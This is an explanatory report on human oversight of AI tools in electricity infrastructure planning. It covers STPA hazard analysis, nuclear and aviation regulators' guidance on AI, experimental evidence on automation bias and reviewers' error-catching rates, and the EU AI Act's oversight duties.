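Everyone in the substation example could do their job as specified, and the city could still get a substation it doesn't need. Leveson and Thomas (2018) built the method in their *STPA Handbook* around cases like this. They argue that traditional hazard analysis looks for parts that fail at random, and that neither software nor people fail that way. In one of their cases, the Mars Polar Lander, the leg sensors gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was expected, but the software requirements didn't mention it, so the software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

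STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, treats safety as a matter of control. It has four steps.

The analyst begins with losses, which can involve anything that stakeholders value. For the substation, these are blackouts and bills for equipment that nobody uses. The analyst then names the hazards, which are system states that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Designers must be able to control the hazards. Leveson and Thomas point out that a nuclear engineer can't control the wind that might carry radioactive material to a city, but can control its release. Likewise, the utility can't control whether the data centres arrive, but it can control how much it has irrevocably spent before it knows, and how much capacity it would have if they all came. Each constraint requires the system to avoid a hazard. The utility must not commit to permanent capacity ahead of the evidence for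 demand, and it must have enough capacity for the customers it has agreed to serve. These constraints conflict whenever construction takes longer than the evidence takes to arrive.

Next, the analyst draws the control loop. A controller acts on a process, receives feedback, and uses its picture of the process to choose the next action. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* gives the example of a train's door controller, whose picture covers whether the train is moving, whether it is level with the platform, and whether someone is in the doorway. Each of these can be "unknown". Thomas (2018) adds that the picture must include the ways the process can change, and that feedback keeps it up to date.

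In the substation loop, the planner is the controller, and the process is the city's grid together with the projects under way. In her picture, the existing substation carries 100 megawatts and demand will reach 130 by 2034. Her feedback consists of meter readings, the list of applications and the forecast. Her available actions are to approve one of three sites or reject them all. The forecasting software shapes her picture, while the screening tool shortens her list of actions. Her picture also lacks the "unknown" state that the train doors have, so an application counts as demand even when nobody knows whether the developer is serious.

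The third step is to find the circumstances in which each action would be unsafe. The analyst considers taking the action, not taking it, taking it too early or too late, and carrying on for too long or stopping too soon. For the substation, this produces decisions such as these:

- The planner approves a site when half of the data-centre demand is speculative.
- She rejects all three sites when the demand is real and no customer contract is in place.
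- She approves a site before any developer has committed money, or too late for builders to finish by 2034.
- The utility continues building after the developers have withdrawn.

Finally, the analyst works out how each of these could happen. The planner might approve an unnecessary site because nobody tells her how many past applicants used their connections, because she mistakes a cautious figure for the most likely one, or because the contract isn't on her list. STPA also covers sound decisions that nobody carries out, such as postponing the project after the purchasing department has already ordered the transformer. Each scenario leads to a requirement. The forecast should label applications as committed, speculative or unknown, the shortlist should include at least one option that the utility can reverse, and purchasing should wait for her approval.

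Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and more, at much lower cost. Their claim deserves some caution because they are promoting their own method. STPA also ranks problems by the losses they lead to and doesn't estimate how likely they are, so a utility with forty scenarios and a small budget has to use its own judgement about which to address. Its advantage for planning is that it finds the missing contract, which a calculation of how often reviewers miss errors would never reveal, because the reviewer made no error.

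### What nuclear and aviation regulators ask of AI

In September 2024 the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States (CNSC, ONR and US NRC) jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. According to ONR's *New paper's international considerations for AI in the nuclear sector* (2024), it was the first time international regulators had worked together on principles for AI in the nuclear sector. The principles aren't binding, and each regulator still makes its own assessments.

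The regulators sort AI systems by how much a failure would matter and how independently the system acts. Planning belongs with the systems whose failure could be serious but whose output people can check before using it. The regulators' examples in this category are tools that help design or maintain safety systems. They want a robust verification process for such tools, because an unnoticed error could significantly affect safety even when people had plenty of time to find it.

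They also warn about tools that seem harmless. An AI system might analyse maintenance records at a reactor's turbine plant and recommend less maintenance. The turbine might then trip more often, which could shut down the reactor more often and put extra demand on its safety systems. Similarly, when a screening tool discards options, each exclusion may look minor.

CNSC, ONR and US NRC state that no method exists to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail, and that testing alone can't give significant assurance. They therefore look for confidence elsewhere in the system. Simpler, conventional software can limit what the AI outputs, and several independent layers of defence can ensure that safety never depends on just one. They don't assume that a person is an adequate layer, because someone who comes to trust a system that usually works may stop monitoring it. They suggest keeping a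 minimum level of qualification for jobs that AI assists. They also note that using the same AI at several reactor sites could lead to common-cause failure. The planning equivalent would be neighbouring utilities that buy the same forecast and all overbuild in the same years. The International Atomic Energy Agency has also published a technical report on the subject, *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*.

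Aviation has gone further in defining the human role. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, set out three levels in the second issue of its concept paper on AI in March 2024. At Level 1, the AI adds to what a person can perceive and analyse (1A) or helps them choose what to do (1B), but the person makes every decision and carries out every action. At Level 2, the AI can also choose and carry out actions, while the person oversees it, can override it at any time and remains accountable. EASA divides this level into cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B). At Level 3, the AI has full authority, with a person safeguarding it remotely (3A) or with no supervision (3B). EASA accepts that accountability would need rethinking at that level.

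Most planning tools are at Level 1. Raphson looks closer to Level 2, because its agents choose and make repairs between an engineer's two reviews. But Level 2 assumes the person can oversee and override the system throughout. EASA also restricts how critical an application may be. At first, it will accept supervised machine learning, which learns from labelled examples, only outside the most critical assurance levels.

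In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which extends it to Level 3, and took comments until August.

In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic. The most useful rule for planners is the paper's proposed test for AI tools that approved organisations use in their own work. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such verification, the tool has to qualify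 to a standard that matches the risk.

### From the control room to the planning office

A utility could adopt EASA's rule almost unchanged. For each forecasting or screening tool, it would either check the results against evidence the tool didn't use or prove that the tool itself is reliable. A reviewer who reads the tool's explanation and signs does neither. Independent checks are easier to arrange in planning than in a control room because planners have time to collect other data.

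Competence matters just as much in planning, but it is harder to maintain. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand briefly each shift, or giving them a simulator. A planner could forecast a few substations a year without the software, or rework old decisions using only what was known then and compare the results with what happened. However, the old cases will mostly predate the boom in data centres. Bainbridge recognised the same limit in simulators, which cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, and concluded that training should teach general strategies.

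Planners could also use a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British regulations require one for offshore oil and gas installations. For a forecast, it would set out what the utility uses the forecast for, how it performed on past data, where it is weak and what would happen if it were wrong. A safety case normally has to guard against error in only one direction, so an engineer who is unsure how strong a vessel must be can make it thicker. But a planner who adds a margin to the forecast makes blackouts less likely and unused equipment more likely, so a planning case has to argue that the figure is neither too low nor too high.

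The fallback needs adapting for the same reason. Many plants have a safe state, usually shutdown. Bainbridge contrasted these with an aircraft in flight, which the crew must stabilise because they can't switch it off. Planning is closer to the aircraft, because refusing to build can also cause harm. In the substation example, the nearest thing to a stable state is the customer contract, which would cover demand of up to 115 megawatts while the utility finds out which data centres are real.

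Alarms and emergency stops work poorly in infrastructure planning. An alarm compares a measurement with a limit, and nobody can measure 2034 demand today. A utility can set triggers on things it can measure now, such as the share of applicants who have bought land, but it has to decide in advance what it would do when one is reached. A stop button, which EU law requires for some AI systems, would halt the forecasting software but would not cancel a transformer the utility had already ordered.

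Slow feedback also makes reviewers hard to test. HSE explains that the reliability of simpler protective systems depends critically on how often someone tests them, because a hidden fault lasts until the next test. A utility can test its reviewers by planting errors in copies of old studies. Bainbridge advised against adding failures to a live system, because operators would stop trusting it. Such a test measures how well reviewers find the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. Those errors are unlikely to include an assumption that the whole utility shares, such as counting every application as demand, unless an outsider designs the test.

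## How well do people catch a model's errors?

The 10 percent miss rate in the safety calculations above was invented. Researchers have measured real miss rates by giving people a computer's advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and counting the errors they miss. Most of the people tested were doctors or online volunteers. The results vary enormously, partly because the tasks differ and partly because the researchers count different things.

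### Following bad advice

Automation bias, which Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions by name, leads to two types of error. A person makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, and an error of omission by missing a problem that the machine didn't flag. Research on this bias began in aviation and later spread to medicine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) summarises the medical findings. A 2012 review found that wrong advice overturned correct judgements at a rate of 6 to 11 percent, and a 2017 meta-analysis found that faulty decision support made a wrong clinical judgement 26 percent more likely. Studies also found errors of omission. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), wrong prompts from cancer-detection software made image readers miss cancers that they had caught without it. The software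 in these older studies was far weaker than the AI of 2026.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which made the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 percent and 46 percent. There was no AI product, so the experiment measured how people respond to advice they think comes from one.

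Rosbach and colleagues found a much lower rate using a narrower measure. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate beside each image. The AI made the experts more accurate overall, but about 7 percent of the time, wrong advice overturned an estimate that had been right. The mammography figures, by contrast, count every wrong rating given alongside wrong advice, including those the radiologist might have got wrong anyway.

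The pathology experiment resembles planning in one useful way, because the answer was a number and people could move part of the way towards the advice. Psychologists measure this movement as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the planner in the substation example would have put the 2034 peak at 110 megawatts, sees the software's 130, and settles on 120. She has moved 10 of the 20 megawatts towards the software's figure, so her weight of advice is 0.5. According to Rosbach and colleagues, people in earlier research typically moved about 30 percent of the way, and general practitioners assessing cancer risk with an AI moved 54 percent. In their own experiment, the AI's number counted for nearly as much as the expert's first estimate. Moving halfway is reasonable if the advice is sound and independent. But if the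 130 includes demand from speculative data centres, the planner is now 10 megawatts too high, and a study that counted only people who adopted the software's answer would miss her error.

Other recent studies suggest that how well people catch errors depends on who is checking and how much effort a correction takes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. The public switched to wrong advice in 9.0 percent of cases and the cadets in 3.9 percent. The experiment didn't measure omission errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra effort. People who viewed AI favourably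 also corrected fewer.

Planners might do better than most of these participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answer. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the studies that did find bias among such experts had much weaker evidence of it. But the mammography experiment also tested experts on their own kind of task, and they did very badly. The survey also found that most of the studies showing bias involved predictions, which are harder to check, and a demand forecast for 2034 is very hard to check.

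### Does adding a person improve the result?

Whether a reviewer improves on a model depends on both how many errors they catch and how many right answers they change. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, therefore looked at overall performance. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations.

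On average, people working with AI did much better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was slightly larger in the experiments that involved choosing from a fixed set of options, which made up most of the total. In the few that asked people to create something, such as a text or an image, people and AI together did a little better than either alone, although that gain could have been due to chance.

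The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In classifying bird photographs, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

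The results behind these averages vary widely, and the experiments all predate the AI of 2026. Better models presumably now outperform people at many tasks where people used to do better. In planning, nobody knows whether the planner or the model is better at a given forecast, because scoring both would take years.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. The centre recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend to. Each professional saw 12 pairs of real applicants and earned more for choosing one who performed well. About a third had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic"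 one that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, the professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI they had tended to favour women, but with the generic AI they discriminated against them. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. Yet the professionals didn't follow either AI closely. Even when the AI's recommendation clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, and most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. So people can follow an AI too little to benefit from its accuracy and still adopt its biases. In its own summary of the work, the Commission concluded that human oversight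 alone is insufficient (EU Policy Lab, 2025). A vendor's warning that its forecast is weak on data centres may likewise fail to make a planner more sceptical.

### Tests with grid operators

There seems to be no published experiment on whether infrastructure planners catch an AI model's errors, although one could easily have been missed. The closest work is on control rooms. The EU research project AI4REALNET studies AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic. The use cases that Mussi and colleagues describe for it are all operational, such as relieving overloaded power lines or rescheduling trains.

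Within that project, *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) tested GridOptions, which recommends ways to prevent overloads on the Dutch grid operator TenneT's network up to a day ahead. All eight of the tool's users, who are senior operators, took part and completed the set tasks, though some needed help. The three who went on to use it freely reported almost no workload, and trust among the eight was moderate, at 69 out of 100. But the researchers never gave the operators a poor recommendation, so the study doesn't show whether they would have noticed one. The researchers say future tests could include such cases. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* reports that by September 2025 the project had defined 62 performance measures, 12 test scenarios, and methods for assessing trust and workload, but it gives no results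 on how well people catch errors.

### Forecasters who overrule the software

The closest evidence to planning comes from companies that forecast sales. Their software produces a forecast, their planners change it if they think they know better, and a few weeks later the company can compare both versions with actual sales. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four such companies. In three of them, the planners' changes improved accuracy on average. Large changes tended to help most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Lowering a forecast was much more likely to improve it than raising it.

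An earlier version of the analysis, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, shows how large the difference was.

| Adjustment | Average error before | Average error after | Moved in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three manufacturers, upwards | 29% | 40% | 34% |
| Three manufacturers, downwards | 47% | 27% | 28% |
| One retailer, upwards | 32% | 65% | 51% |
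| One retailer, downwards | 41% | 29% | 21% |

The retailer's planners were about as good as a coin toss at choosing when to raise a forecast. The manufacturers' planners did better than their average errors suggest. Their upward changes cut the median error slightly, from 20 to 18 percent, but some very bad changes pulled the average up. Fildes and colleagues attribute the pattern to optimism, saying that planners misread good news about the market or made too much of it. They also found that expecting a rise too early didn't explain most of the mistakes.

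Better software hasn't removed the pattern. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) examined 30 million AI-generated forecasts from a large European retailer. Planners made large increases more often than large cuts, and the increases were often inaccurate. The cuts were generally more accurate but too few to compensate, so on average the planners' changes didn't improve accuracy. Having a second person review the changes may not fix this. In *Guiding supervisors in artificial intelligence-enabled forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee, 2025), supervisors chose between an AI's forecast and a planner's revision. They were too optimistic about the revisions, even though they had figures on how often such changes helped.

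Some planners have information that the software lacks. Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, randomly assigned 1,888 products sold by a Chinese online retailer to three levels of human involvement, using 15 experienced forecasters. People helped most when the forecast horizon was long and uncertainty was low, and least when the horizon was short and uncertainty was high. The forecasts covered 13 weeks, however, so the long-horizon result has little bearing on planning a substation. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites a field study with the opposite result on uncertainty, in which warehouse planners matched a statistical forecast for steady products and beat it for highly variable ones.

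Changes to a forecast have the best record when they are large, downward and based on information the model lacked. The planner in the growing city would be making this type of change if she cut the forecast by 20 megawatts because she had learned that half the data centres had no land. Small upward changes made without new information, such as adding 3 megawatts because the total looked low, have the worst record.

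### What happens to 500 studies

All the figures in this example are invented. An AI tool screens 500 connection studies, of which 25 are seriously wrong. A reviewer catches 60 percent of the wrong ones but also flags 10 percent of the sound ones.

| | Seriously wrong | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer flags | 15 | about 48 | about 63 |
| Reviewer passes | 10 | about 427 | about 437 |
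| Total | 25 | 475 | 500 |

The review more than halves the error rate, from 5 percent of all studies to 2.3 percent of those that pass. But three out of four flags are false alarms. If each false alarm takes two days to investigate, the utility spends about 95 working days on studies without errors, and a manager may tell the reviewer to flag less. If the reviewer then flags half as many flawed studies and half as many sound ones, false alarms fall to 24, but the reviewer misses 17 or 18 of the 25 errors.

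The benefit of review also depends on what the reviewer does with the studies she flags. Suppose she repairs every real error she finds, but in a tenth of her false alarms she replaces a sound result with a wrong one. She then repairs 15 studies and spoils about 5, leaving about 10 fewer wrong studies. If a better tool gets only 5 of the 500 wrong, the same reviewer repairs 3 studies and again spoils about 5, leaving about 2 more wrong studies than before. She repairs as many studies as she spoils when about 8 of the 500 are wrong.

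The reviewer is as good as before, but she has fewer errors to find and almost as many sound studies to spoil. This may partly explain why people reduced performance in so many of the experiments where the AI was better. A utility can avoid most of the harm if a reviewer's flag triggers a rerun with different data instead of an immediate correction. Counting wrong studies also gives them all equal weight, even though a missed error might lead a utility to build a substation by mistake and a spoiled study might cause a week's delay.

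### What might raise the catch rate

Explanations are the most popular remedy but have the weakest record. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals saw how much each characteristic had contributed to an applicant's grade, but the generic AI still influenced them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, notes that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Explanations seem to help only when they make the answer easier to check than to work out from scratch. In that situation they reduce over-reliance, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). For a forecast of 130 megawatts, a list of the applications behind the number, with a column showing who owns land, would make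 checking easier in this way, but a paragraph explaining the forecast would not.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer has better support, and *Trusting the Tool* lists it among the measures that reduce over-reliance. It doesn't eliminate over-reliance, since the cadets and the public both gave their own answers first and some still switched to wrong advice. A planner can't produce a complete forecast by hand for every study, but before opening the results she could write down the range she expects for the peak and the share of the data centres she thinks developers will build. If the model's answer falls outside her range, she has a reason to check both the model and her own estimate.

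The evidence on training is mostly indirect. Cadets did better than the public, but they differ from the public in many ways besides training. Professional experience reduced reliance on the AI in the pathology experiment. It also limited errors in the mammography experiment, though very experienced readers still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from a language model when they receive training in AI. Training may need to be specific. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. A planning department could give its staff the record of past forecast adjustments, broken down by the size and direction of the adjustment,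 though Khosrowabadi and colleagues' experiments with supervisors suggest that people only partly use such statistics.

None of these experiments tested whether planting errors in the work keeps reviewers alert. The idea is plausible because a long run of correct output may lead people to stop checking, and the mammography experiment began with ten correct suggestions. The evidence so far better supports using planted errors to measure reviewers' performance than to improve it.

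None of them directly tested a lighter workload either. Rosbach and colleagues limited the time for half of their images. Wrong advice overturned correct estimates no more often under the limit, but the resulting errors were larger because people relied more on the AI. The researchers report that time pressure increased reliance on automation in some earlier studies and reduced it in others. More time would probably make a planner's errors smaller.

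GridOptions shows evidence for and against a range of options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. This would have kept the customer contract in the planner's view. Viebahn and colleagues argue that the approach also reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance, but nobody has yet tested that claim with bad options on the list.

### More studies than anyone can read

A reviewer who works 1,600 hours a year can spend a little over three hours on each study if there are 500 a year. If AI agents produce 5,000 a year, she has 19 minutes for each. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes a first step towards such agents, which would run studies for a transmission operator. It lists human oversight and traceable records among the requirements, but the evaluation is still being planned.

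In nineteen minutes, a reviewer can read a study's summary, which is the part most likely to look right. She could instead review fewer studies and read each one properly. At the same invented rates, 250 of the 5,000 studies are seriously wrong. If she reads 500 chosen at random, she can expect to find 15 errors, leaving 235 in the full set. This does little to repair the studies one by one. But if 9 of the 15 errors come from counting every data-centre application as demand, the utility can correct that assumption once and rerun every study that used it. Sampling therefore works best against common-cause failures, which a second sign-off tends to miss, provided the reviewer has independent data and someone looks for the cause of each error.

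Random sampling is a poor way to catch errors in the most expensive decisions, so the reviewer should also read every study that would commit the utility to building something, whether or not the screening tool flagged it.

A utility could also use another AI to do the checking. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a language model makes the forecast adjustments that planners used to make and must attach evidence to each one, which human planners often fail to do. *JudgeCast* (2026), a forecasting system that makes its own adjustments, made two mistakes that Fildes and colleagues also saw in human planners: it sometimes moved forecasts in a dataset from PJM in the wrong direction, and it sometimes changed forecasts that were already nearly right. An AI checker can read all 5,000 studies, but someone still has to measure how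 many errors it misses.

### Whether to require a human check at all

Green's 2022 survey of oversight policies concludes that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed tools. If people can't reliably catch a tool's errors, requiring a person to oversee it makes the tool look safe without making it safe, and gives an agency a reason to adopt something it should have rejected. The experiments above mostly support the premise that people can't reliably catch errors, though they don't show that oversight always fails. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* cites child-welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's mistakes, but also an experiment in which people never learned to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. It proposes testing oversight before relying on it. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for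 the German research institute ZEW, adds that if a test finds that oversight fails to prevent harm, or makes it worse, nobody should rely on that oversight.

Others object to human review for the opposite reason. They argue that a model may outperform its reviewer, in which case the reviewer's changes are mostly noise. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74, a difference that could have been due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The models of 2026 are much stronger, so this argument now applies to more tasks. Stronger models may also make rarer and less obvious mistakes, which would be harder for a reviewer to catch.

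Defenders of human review reply that people contribute things an accuracy score leaves out. A planner may know that a developer has quietly withdrawn, or that a town will fight a particular route. How much blackout risk to accept in return for lower bills is a question of values, which a more accurate forecast doesn't settle. *Better together*, an analysis of the AI Act, ties human oversight to fairness, which it takes to include accountability and empathy. These contributions aren't always good. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment favoured applicants like themselves, and they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted.

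The argument against human correction is strong for a calculation with a known answer, such as the flow on a line under a specified pattern of demand. A planner who dislikes the result should rerun the calculation rather than overwrite the result. The argument is weaker for the 2034 forecast of data-centre demand, because it assumes that someone has shown the model to be better than people. The hotel reviews, diagnoses and retail forecasts could all be scored against known answers, but this forecast can't be yet. People who can telephone the developers could find out the most about future demand.

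## What does the EU AI Act require of human oversight?

The European Union has already decided that people must oversee some AI systems. Its AI Act of 2024 reserves its main duties for "high-risk" systems, and Article 14 makes human oversight one of those duties. The Act splits the work between a provider, which develops or markets the system, and a deployer, which uses it. In the substation example, the forecasting vendor would be the provider and the utility the deployer, if the forecast counted as high-risk. (Whether planning tools do is a separate question, with a less certain answer.)

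Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* lists starting dates of 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for another. The EU postponed the dates in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) but did not change the wording of Article 14.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

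Paragraph 1, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A vendor whose forecast nobody can question doesn't meet this duty by advising the utility to review the results carefully. However, the required oversight covers only the period of use. A utility may use a forecast for a few weeks to plan a substation that it will run for forty years, and Article 14 doesn't require anyone to go back in 2034 and compare the forecast with actual demand.

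Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. It especially concerns risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. A planning forecast that is too low falls within this purpose because it can cause blackouts, which endanger people. Forecasting too high is also a serious planning failure, because customers pay for equipment they don't need, but it is hardly a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A reviewer could therefore achieve Article 14's purpose and still approve unnecessary equipment.

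Under paragraph 3, oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a vendor could add a column to the forecast that marks each data-centre application as committed, speculative or unknown. It could also instruct the utility to call every developer that has applied for more than 20 megawatts. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, adds that providers must build in constraints that the system can't override. For an assistant like Raphson, a constraint might stop its agents from changing an assumption about a generator without an engineer's approval. In every case the provider identifies the measures, even though it may not know how many studies the planner has to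 complete or by when.

Under paragraph 4, the people assigned to oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and intervene or stop the system. The Act assigns oversight to "natural persons", so an AI checker can help them but can't replace them.

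The last two abilities are the easiest to test. An inspector can press the stop button and see what happens, although it is unclear what the "safe state" that Article 14 requires would be for a forecast. An inspector can also check whether the planner can replace 130 megawatts with 110, whether the software carries the new figure through to the screening stage, and whether she needs anyone's permission. But these checks would miss the main problem in the substation example, which is that the planner doesn't know the software dropped the customer contract, even though she can disregard the output by rejecting all three sites. Article 14 gives her no express right to see discarded options. She would have to argue that she can't understand the tool's limits without seeing them.

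Understanding and interpretation can be tested with more effort. A utility could show its planners a forecast and ask whether 130 megawatts is the most likely peak or a cautious figure. It could also plant anomalies and count how many the planners notice. The Act requires them to understand "properly" and monitor "duly", but it doesn't set a limit on wrong answers or missed anomalies.

Article 14's wording is weakest on automation bias, because the overseer only has to remain aware of the tendency. A planner could understand automation bias and still accept every wrong forecast she is given. Effective oversight depends on whether she catches the errors, and measuring that takes more cases than a utility might expect. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the utility plants 20 wrong forecasts and she catches 12. Her measured catch rate is 60 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval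 runs from about 36 to 81 percent, so she could be missing anywhere from a fifth to nearly two-thirds of the errors. If she catches 120 out of 200, the interval narrows to about 53 to 67 percent. Article 14 does not specify a number of test cases or a pass mark.

Only paragraph 5 of the article specifies a number of people. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. No similar rule applies to infrastructure. Adding one would help little unless the second planner had different evidence, because two planners who rely on the same evidence can both be misled by the same error, which safety engineers call a common-cause failure.

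### What the deployer has to add

The overseer is supposed to learn about the system largely from its instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires these to state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy the provider measured in tests, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. They must also describe the oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the system's logs. They must include details of the input and training data only "when appropriate".

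This would help with one of the failures in the substation example, where the vendor's modellers knew that the forecast was weak on data centres and the planner didn't. The vendor would have to describe the weakness in the instructions. That warning might not change the planner's decision, since the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed a biased AI despite a warning. The vendor also can't disclose weaknesses it hasn't found. If nobody has compared past applications with the connections that customers went on to use, the vendor may report only that the forecast performed well on historical data.

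The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's own duties. The deployer must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It can organise its staff as it likes to do this. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk of the kind the Act covers, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities.

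A less noticed duty could matter more for planning. A deployer that controls the input data must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The utility controls its own list of applications, so it would have to check whether a list full of speculative data centres represents future demand. This check addresses the shared error that a second reviewer would miss.

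The deployer must also keep the automatic system logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is very short compared with the time it takes to plan and build a substation. If a developer withdraws two years after the study, the log showing that the forecast included its application may be gone. A utility that took the system's purpose seriously in setting the period would keep the logs at least until the substation was in use, and probably much longer.

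Competence, training, authority and support cover much of what Sterz and colleagues require for effective oversight. Authority roughly corresponds to their condition of causal power, and competence, together with the instructions for use, to epistemic access. Time isn't on the list, so a regulator would have to treat it as part of "support". Nothing on the list corresponds to fitting intentions, so a utility could appoint a trained, senior planner with full authority to reject the forecast and still pay her a bonus for delivering projects on time.

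Many organisations seem far from meeting even the explicit requirements. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked to show who oversees a system point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. The law firm DLA Piper describes governance documents that keep a person "in the loop" while the actual workflow gives that person limited time and information. Some deployers must write a fundamental rights impact assessment, which would force them to describe their oversight in more detail. But the Act exempts the critical-infrastructure systems on its high-risk list from that assessment, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

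### Spain's guideline and the draft European standard

Spain's AI supervisory agency set out practical measures for implementing Article 14 in a non-binding guideline that came out of a pilot scheme with companies (AESIA, 2025). The guideline illustrates the measures with two imagined systems, one that proposes insulin doses and one that proposes welfare payments to families.

Its most useful idea is a "forced error" mode, a function the provider builds to produce wrong outputs deliberately. The deployer uses it before launch and in training to see whether staff catch the errors. In the insulin example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to spot the error, mark it and enter the correct dose. AESIA wants this mode to work only in test environments, because in live use it could cause a real mistake. A forecasting vendor could build the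 same thing, for example by doubling the data-centre demand in a copy of an old study.

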